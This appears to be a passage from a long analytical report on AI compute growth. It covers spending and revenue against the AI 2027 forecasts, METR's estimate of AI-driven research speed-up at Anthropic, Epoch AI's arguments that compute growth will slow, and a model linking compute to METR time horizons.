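| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | 2% | 2% | 4% |

By the end of 2027, 6 percent of the lab's compute is enough to run 600,000 copies of its AI researcher, each thinking at about 43 times human speed. Dean keeps the share at 6 percent because more copies would not have enough compute for their experiments.

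AI 2027 estimates that AI researchers multiply the pace of AI research by 4 in the first quarter of 2027, then by 10, 50 and 2,000 in the next three quarters. If better methods normally make compute three times as effective each year, then at ten times the normal pace the lab fits 2.5 years of progress into the second quarter, and its compute becomes about 16 times as effective. New chips add only a factor of 1.3 in the same three months. From mid-2027, spending therefore has little influence on the scenario's dates.

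Before then it has much more, because the lab needs a model good enough to do research. The table shows roughly when the lab would reach the effective compute that Dean's growth rates give it in early 2027. The calculation starts from early 2025 and assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. The last column assumes instead that algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

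| Yearly growth in the lab's spending | Delay if algorithms keep their pace | Delay if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4× (Dean) | None | None |
| 1.2× | 10 months | 2.7 years |
| None | 15 months | 5.2 years |

### Whether experiments limit the speed-up

Software-driven acceleration happens when AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress quickens without matching growth in compute. Skeptics object that these systems would soon run short of chips for experiments. Dean partly agrees and expects this shortage to limit progress more and more, which is why OpenBrain eventually gives experiments more than a third of its chips.

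The disagreement is about how far extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments. Two simple formulas show the range. L is research labor and C is experiment compute, each as a multiple of its 2026 level:

- easy substitution: research = L^0.5 × C^0.5
- hard substitution: research = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

Dean forecasts that AI researchers in late 2027 will do the work of about 26 million people. If the lab had a human staff of 1,000, L is 26,000. Experiment compute rises from 240,000 to 5.25 million H100e, so C is 22. Research becomes about 750 times as fast if labor and compute are easy to substitute for each other, and 44 times as fast if they are hard to substitute. Dean's figure is 2,000, so he must also expect AI researchers to choose better experiments than people do.

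If the lab's compute had stayed at its 2026 average of 4 million H100e instead of growing to 15 million, both results would be 3.75 times smaller, about 200 and 12. Even a 12-fold speedup would fit a year of ordinary research into a month. A spending freeze at the end of 2026 would therefore slow this part of the scenario but not stop it.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defends the optimistic side in a passage that the Scene Wiki reproduces. He argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that algorithms account for about half of the growth in effective compute since 2020. If compute stopped growing but algorithms improved ten times as fast, AI would still improve five times as fast as before.

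Whether the acceleration could sustain itself without new chips is a harder question. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a formal model of it in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A simple version of the problem starts from two facts. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is also harder to find. If S is algorithmic efficiency, a is labor's exponent in the easy-substitution formula (0.5 above) and b measures how quickly improvements get harder, then with fixed experiment compute:

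- growth rate of S ∝ S^(a − b)

Progress speeds up by itself only if a is larger than b. If b is 0.7, research that needed only labor (a = 1) would keep accelerating, while research that depended equally on labor and experiments (a = 0.5) would slow down without more chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute that some experiments need, which supports the more optimistic view, but testing a method on the largest models still takes a great deal of compute.

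### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its researchers from August to October 2026. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI, with a rough guess of 80 percent.

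In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms and compute normally contribute half each, and compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithmic progress must have become 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). Under hard substitution, extra labor alone could never more than double the pace of research, so METR's central estimate is evidence against the most pessimistic view of experiments. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, which would require algorithms to improve 1.5 times as fast.

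Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agreed AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to know by how much.

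METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both factors would exaggerate the speed-up. When METR included models from every developer, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

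The speed of individual researchers is weaker evidence, because a lab that runs the same experiments with faster researchers does not speed up as much as they do. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that under standard economic models this means AI coding tools at least doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported working about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

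This evidence does not test whether research can speed up without more chips, because Anthropic was buying more chips throughout. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were 329 percent higher than a year earlier. METR excluded faster growth in training compute as a cause, but Anthropic may have had far more compute for experiments.

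### Spending and revenue against the forecast

Spending has run at or above Dean's path.

| | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World AI data center spending, 2026 | $600 billion | Near $1 trillion at an annual rate |
| Leading lab's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading lab's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Leading lab's average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100e | From 0.4 to 1.7 million during the year (OpenAI) |
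| Leading lab's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $33 billion in nine months (Anthropic) |

The 2026 figure comes from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI compares it with media reports of the company's 2025 spending. The world's compute stock roughly tripled in 2025, whereas Dean had expected it to double.

The $1 trillion is capex, while OpenAI's $50 billion goes largely to cloud companies as rent for chips they have already bought, so adding the two would count some of the same hardware twice. Dean gives two sets of figures for the lab's compute spending from 2025 to 2027. His table of costs and revenue has $16, $40 and $100 billion, while his table of how the lab uses its compute has $12.5, $30 and $120 billion. Brockman's $50 billion is 25 percent above Dean's higher estimate for 2026 and 67 percent above the lower one.

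The revenue comparison also needs care because it sets one fictional lab against two real ones. Dean took OpenAI as the leader, and OpenAI has the compute he projected, but Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at about 10 times. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined revenue growth of the frontier labs rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026.

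Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, above the $45 billion that Dean gave his leading lab.

Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, though. Quarterly revenue rose 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second and 1.5-fold from the second to the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss, losing $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second.

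The filing's figures imply that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were about $19 billion over nine months, or 57 percent of revenue, well below the 89 percent that Dean expected the leading lab to spend on compute in 2026. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Most of that spending depends on continued growth.

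### Spending as a predictor of progress

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and found that progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. Lab revenue was at 80 percent of its predicted level, but AI's speed-up of research was at only 17 percent. Someone who was apparently one of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

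By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. They had dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 from the grading, so those predictions did not contribute to the higher score. They attributed part of the poor result on research speed-up to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, which meant the real world had started further behind than they thought.

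METR's report then pointed to a smaller speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. The same reasoning applied to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers gives a speed-up of only about 1.3, which would shrink or eliminate that lead. Estimates of research speed-up changed a lot during 2026, while spending stayed on or above its projected path. Dean forecast spending well, and spending predicted the labs' compute well, but it was a poor guide to how much faster that compute would let them work.

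Ramez Naam, a technology writer, also thinks the benchmark scores are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied. His data come mostly from OpenAI and METR's mostly from Anthropic, so both could be right. But METR's index consists of well-specified tasks, and Naam argues that real research is rarely so well specified.

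### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has since built a separate model to forecast when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone. At that point, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

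The model's most uncertain input is the amount of effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The team originally estimated this from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows how long the tasks would need to be. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate the requirement, based on coding speed-up and lab revenue.

The simplest version of the speed-up method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If the speed-up in August was only 1.2, the high end of the estimate from an earlier METR study that METR thought was biased downward, the date moves to about May 2029.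 The calculation doesn't include spending, although slower growth in compute could lengthen the doubling time.

Compute growth directly affects the revenue method's forecast. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading lab's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the leading score has been rising about 15 points a year. Suppose, for illustration, that Automated Coder arrives when one lab earns $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion annualized, so the index would need to rise 17.5 points, which would take 14 months at the current pace. If slower data center construction cut the index's growth to 10 points a year, it would take 21 months.

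Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI capability. A lab can earn more by raising its prices or by moving chips from research to serving customers, and it can earn less if competitors undercut it. Lifland and colleagues therefore assume that the leading lab's revenue is now growing 5- to 7-fold a year rather than 10-fold. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing for a year at its rate from the second quarter to the third, it would increase 4.6-fold.

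All three methods gave nearly the same date with Kokotajlo's inputs. He took this as some reason for more confidence, since he had chosen the inputs without working out what they implied. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs to all three methods, and the team acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced his guesses.

The model takes its compute path as an input. The team had not updated that path since December 2025, and Brendan Halstead wrote in August that he had become more optimistic about AI capex since then. The model also leaves out any AI contribution to chip design or manufacturing, which Halstead thinks makes its slowest takeoffs too slow. Compute matters more in the August version because a lab must now retrain its AI model before it benefits from better algorithms. The team can also use that version to estimate how much a policy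 restricting compute would delay progress.

After METR's report, the team kept only the model's simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI for which a company would be willing to replace its entire human research staff, was February 2027. Under the most aggressive forecast in August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and everyone on the team now thinks this AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

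If the forecasts for 2027 are right, the growth of compute after that year matters much less. If they are wrong, real labs like the fictional OpenBrain will still need more chips, and Dean expects a wafer shortage to slow the growth of chip production after 2027 from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, the compute produced each year would then grow about 1.7-fold instead of 2.25-fold. The world's stock of compute would still double in 2028, but a lab that already uses a fifth of it could not keep increasing its compute 3.4-fold a year for long.

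## Two arguments that compute growth will slow before 2030

Besides the wafer shortage that Dean expects, researchers at Epoch AI have given two reasons why compute growth may slow before 2030. Larger projects take longer to build and to pay back, and the leading labs already use so much of the world's compute that they cannot keep growing faster than the rest of the industry for many more years.

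### Longer waits for larger projects

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made the argument about construction times in September 2025. They expect investors to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns at each step. Investors see those returns only after the developer has obtained the chips, trained a model and released it. This wait, the lead time, gets longer as projects get larger.

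| Lab's spending on compute | What the project requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

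Individual projects vary widely around these estimates. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Meta will need four to five years for Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 GW. TSMC expected its Arizona factory to take about three years to build, and permits can add several more years.

Edelman and Ho assume that the wait grows by about one year for each tenfold increase in spending, which matches a straight line through the table's midpoints. The wait grows faster at the highest spending levels, from two years at $30 billion to four or five at $300 billion, so their rule may underestimate it for the largest projects.

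They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in 5.3 years, around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, they move the date to around 2035. Aschenbrenner also expected a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but he meant a single training cluster, while their figure covers all the compute a lab uses.

The delay is that long because it accumulates. Suppose that a step which used to take one year now takes one year plus all the extra lead time built up so far. The total time is then:

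- T + T × D × L / 2

T is the time at the old pace, D is the number of tenfold increases, and L is the extra lead time for each one. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases, so with L at one year the total is 5.3 + 4.9 = 10.2 years from mid-2025, which agrees with their date.

The result is sensitive to L. Edelman and Ho use about a year in their main estimate, but in their caveats they mention 8 months and call 4 months plausible. Their starting point is probably too low. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical 1 GW AI data center at $38 billion. OpenAI was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which would cost about $72 billion at that price. The table shows the year in which a lab's compute would reach $1 trillion.

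| Starting point and yearly growth | No extra lead time | 4 months per tenfold | 8 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion in mid-2025, 2.2× | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 |
| $15 billion in mid-2025, 3× | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| $72 billion at the end of 2025, 2.2× | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |

Longer lead times delay the date in every row. The delay is five years only with Edelman and Ho's own inputs, and the higher starting point cuts it to about two years.

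### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's spending grew faster than the assumed 2.2-fold a year, a rate based on the rise in its compute spending from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. News' *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026) reports that Brockman said in court OpenAI would spend $50 billion that year, about three times the $16 billion it reportedly spent in 2025.

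Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI also raised the compute target it gives investors by more than 40 percent in five months. In Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster, about fourfold a year. It was $433 million in 2023 and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

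This is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems. The labs rent most of their computing capacity, and much of what they rented in 2026 came from data centers that cloud companies had started building one or two years earlier. Delays in projects that need new chip factories would appear only toward the end of the decade.

The size of the largest data centers is a more direct test. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 100,000 H100e at the first Colossus in September 2024 to 300,000 at an Amazon site for Anthropic in June 2025. Construction times had not yet slowed the trend. Growth may pause, however. Cottier (2026, *Largest AI Data Center*) expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expects the record to return to its trend.

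Anthropic's experience supports the part of the argument about construction but not the part about cautious investors. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price. Yet it has not waited for returns on one expansion before committing to the next. Its purchase commitments rose from $55 billion to about $314 billion in nine months, and they are part of the $895 billion it has promised to spend. About $70 billion of the $895 billion falls due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

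Labs have so far been able to borrow, raise or promise the money for compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth. Investors could still become more cautious. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had previously forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

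Edelman and Ho anticipated some of these objections. Better tests might let investors predict a model's earnings before its release, and developers might apply for permits before they have the money. Robots, or a government that treated AI as an emergency, could also speed up construction. They left out the time needed to train enough construction workers, which would lengthen the delay. They still expected a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one than their main estimate.

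### The leading labs' share of the world's compute

The second argument, which Josh You made for Epoch AI in May 2026, is that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry only while other companies still have compute for them to take over. This argument does not depend on how investors behave.

Their share is hard to estimate because labs rarely publish how much compute they use. OpenAI is the exception in that it has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts those figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year and allowing for the time between sale and use. Power roughly tripled each year while compute roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

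The conversion assumes that OpenAI counted only the power for its computing equipment. If OpenAI also counted cooling and other overheads, the compute estimates would be up to 30 percent lower. Spending gives a rough check. At about $1.80 an hour each, $16 billion would rent a million H100e for all of 2025, and the fleet averaged close to that size during the year.

Epoch AI published estimates for five labs in September 2026. The last column shows each estimate divided by the 16 million H100e that were probably operating at the end of 2025.

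| Lab | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

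OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent, within the 15 to 20 percent range that You gave in May. On the lower estimate of 12 million H100e in operation, the two labs had 24 percent. All five together had between 38 and 51 percent.

You then supposed that the top two labs quadruple their compute each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's compute triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

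- years to double the share = ln(2) / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4

Starting from 20 percent, the two labs would use about 40 percent of the world's compute in mid-2028 and more than 80 percent by the end of 2030.

The labs would have to take that compute from other users. Google assigns about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and Meta used about half of its chips in mid-2025 for the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Those systems may earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so the owners will want a high price for the chips. Other companies have reserved much of the remaining cloud capacity under long contracts. The hourly price of renting chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, probably because of OpenAI's and Anthropic's purchases.

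Some of the growth also comes from renting compute from rival labs. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. The deal raises Anthropic's share of the world's compute but leaves the combined share of the five labs unchanged.

### How fast the world's compute is growing

How long the labs can keep increasing their share depends on how fast the total grows, and the total may be growing more slowly than You assumed. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips required over 10 GW, about twice New York City's consumption. Epoch AI estimated at the time that capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). It fitted one trend to quarterly chip sales since 2022, so the estimate included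 the jump in 2023, when sales of Nvidia's H100 rose sharply.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions had grown 2.5-fold per year since 2024, a rate which excludes that jump. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had also not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips, so any slowdown may only reflect a gap between chip generations. The list *AI scaling* gives a separate estimate, from November, of 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity in a year.

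These figures are reasonably consistent. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. Additions 2.5 times as large in 2026 would bring the stock to about 53 million, 2.7 times the year-earlier total. All these counts cover chips sold, including some not yet installed in data centers, without subtracting retired chips.

If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the two labs' share doubles in about a year and a half. Starting from 18 percent, they would need every AI chip in the world by mid-2029. Their growth will probably slow before then. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and its compute perhaps 3.3-fold.

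Once the labs' share of world compute stops rising, their compute can quadruple each year only if the world's does. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, AI spending would have to grow about 2.9-fold a year (4 / 1.4). From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.9 trillion in 2028 and $8.2 trillion in 2029, about 7 percent of world output. You concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Even compute growth of 2.5-fold a year would require spending to grow about 1.8-fold a year, reaching $5.7 trillion in 2030.

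You does not expect progress to stop in 2029, because the stock of compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, and labs could train new models on the hardware they had.

### Moving compute into training

Neither argument directly implies a limit on the size of the largest training run. Edelman and Ho thought that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. Labs have chips to reallocate because most of their compute serves customers or runs experiments.

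How long this can last depends on how fast the lab's total compute is growing. A frontier run that uses 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity takes up a little over a fifth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Suppose a lab starts with a fifth of its chips on its largest run, and the run grows fivefold a year. The table shows when the run would occupy half of the lab's chips.

| Yearly growth in the lab's compute | Time until one run takes half of it |
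|---|---|
| 4× | 4.1 years |
| 3.1× (spending up 2.2×, chips improving 1.4×) | 1.9 years |
| 2.5× (the same as the world) | 1.3 years |

The middle row corresponds to Edelman and Ho's assumptions and agrees with their estimate. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, the labs have longer. But taking chips from experiments slows the search for better algorithms, and taking them from customers reduces the revenue that pays for the next data center. A slowdown in total compute could therefore slow AI progress before the largest training runs stop growing on trend.

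### A slowdown lasting until 2050

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, calculated in 2025 how long a slowdown could last if AI does not become a large enough commercial success. He compared the systems developers use to train frontier models.

| Year | Training system | Speed (16-bit FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10^18 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4 to $5 billion |
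| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22 to $28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projected | | $770 billion |

Nesov considered the 2028 system barely affordable and the 2030 one unaffordable unless AI became much more capable first. If spending stops growing after 2028, training compute increases only as chips get cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems will have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that increase would take ln(2,000) / ln(1.4), or about 22 years, until 2050.

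He expected the second increase to improve models less than the first because developers would have run out of text. Many current models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more training data. He estimated that training such a model on the 2028 system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, almost three times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole indexed web. Developers could repeat the data, but repetition helps less and less after about five passes.

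Some critics thought the 1.4-fold rate was too high and others thought it was too low. One expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, which together give 1.56-fold growth. Nesov accepted a similar figure, reasoning from the dot-com boom. The largest projects of that boom cost $19 to $26 billion in today's money, while the biggest technology companies of 2025 spent about $80 billion a year. If AI investment recovers from a crash in the same way, the richest company of 2050 could afford a training system costing about $840 billion. That would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

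Others pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov calculated that even the largest possible cut, about 60 percent of a system's cost, would save less than three years. Another objection is that the outlook may be worse, because chip companies pay for research out of sales and chips may improve more slowly if AI spending levels off. Nesov replied that price-performance had kept improving for decades without the AI boom, and that the research the boom now pays for has not yet improved chips. If price-performance grew 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, the second increase would take about 42 years.

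Nesov thought this slowdown could not be ruled out, though he did not expect it. It depends on AI earning too little by about 2029. He guessed that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world would bring the leading company about $100 billion a year, too little to support trillion-dollar budgets. Like Aschenbrenner, he thought that AI able to do much of people's paid work could earn far more. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That total exceeded the level at which Nesov thought a single company might stall, but it was less than the cost of the 2028 training system he described.

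## How a compute slowdown would delay longer AI tasks

Nesov measured a slowdown by how many years compute would take to repeat its recent growth. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much later AI would reach particular levels of ability. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

### How METR measures time horizons

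METR gives a model six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of the same tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

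METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes human professionals, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours.

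*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues begin with an equation for the time horizon, Y:

- Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the gain from algorithmic progress, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. Their other equation describes how A improves:

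- yearly change in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A grows too slowly, E^λ outruns A^β and algorithmic progress speeds up. If A grows too fast, progress slows down. Growth therefore settles at the rate where the two keep pace. Writing g for a yearly growth rate in logarithms, so that fourfold growth counts as twice the rate of doubling:

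- g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months while compute grows as fast as it has. The first equation then gives the growth of the horizon:

- g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, the two results combine into:

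- g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_compute

METR's time horizons grew at a roughly constant rate, and so did OpenAI's research and development compute, which Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. If both growth rates are constant, γ must be constant too, so F is a power law and each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If this relationship continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

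Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. A separate estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. Under these two estimates, the horizon's growth rate is 0.89 times that of compute, so a horizon that doubles every seven months corresponds to compute growing 3.8-fold a year.

Better algorithms can't offset a compute slowdown in this model, because they come only from experiments, which need compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out software-driven acceleration. In an appendix, they let human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress too, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

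### The Llama and Qwen test

If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when their time horizons are plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also estimated horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

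The regression fitted one slope to all 30 data points and gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels (R² = 0.906).

The line flattened for the largest models. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest version had too little data for its size and wasted some of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much compute would have produced the same training result with a better balance of model size and data. Using those figures raised R² to 0.949, although some flattening remained. A curve with diminishing returns fitted better, with an R² of 0.972.

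The result supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It provides little evidence about the second, because models within a family share their algorithms. But it is the second equation that makes algorithmic progress slow down along with chip purchases. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, partly because it covers only two families.

### Month-long tasks in 2033

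Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's projection of its own spending up to 2030, which The Information had reported that September. They assumed that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030, and that price-performance would improve as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

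If compute growth slows, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach an 80 percent success rate on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies.

Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown starts. If each doubling then takes r times as long as before:

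- delay = (r − 1) × (time between the start of the slowdown and the date on trend)

If the growth rate halves (r = 2), a milestone due one year after the slowdown starts arrives one year late, and one due three years after it starts arrives three years late. Models reach any given task length at 80 percent success later than at 50 percent, so the delay is longer at the 80 percent standard.

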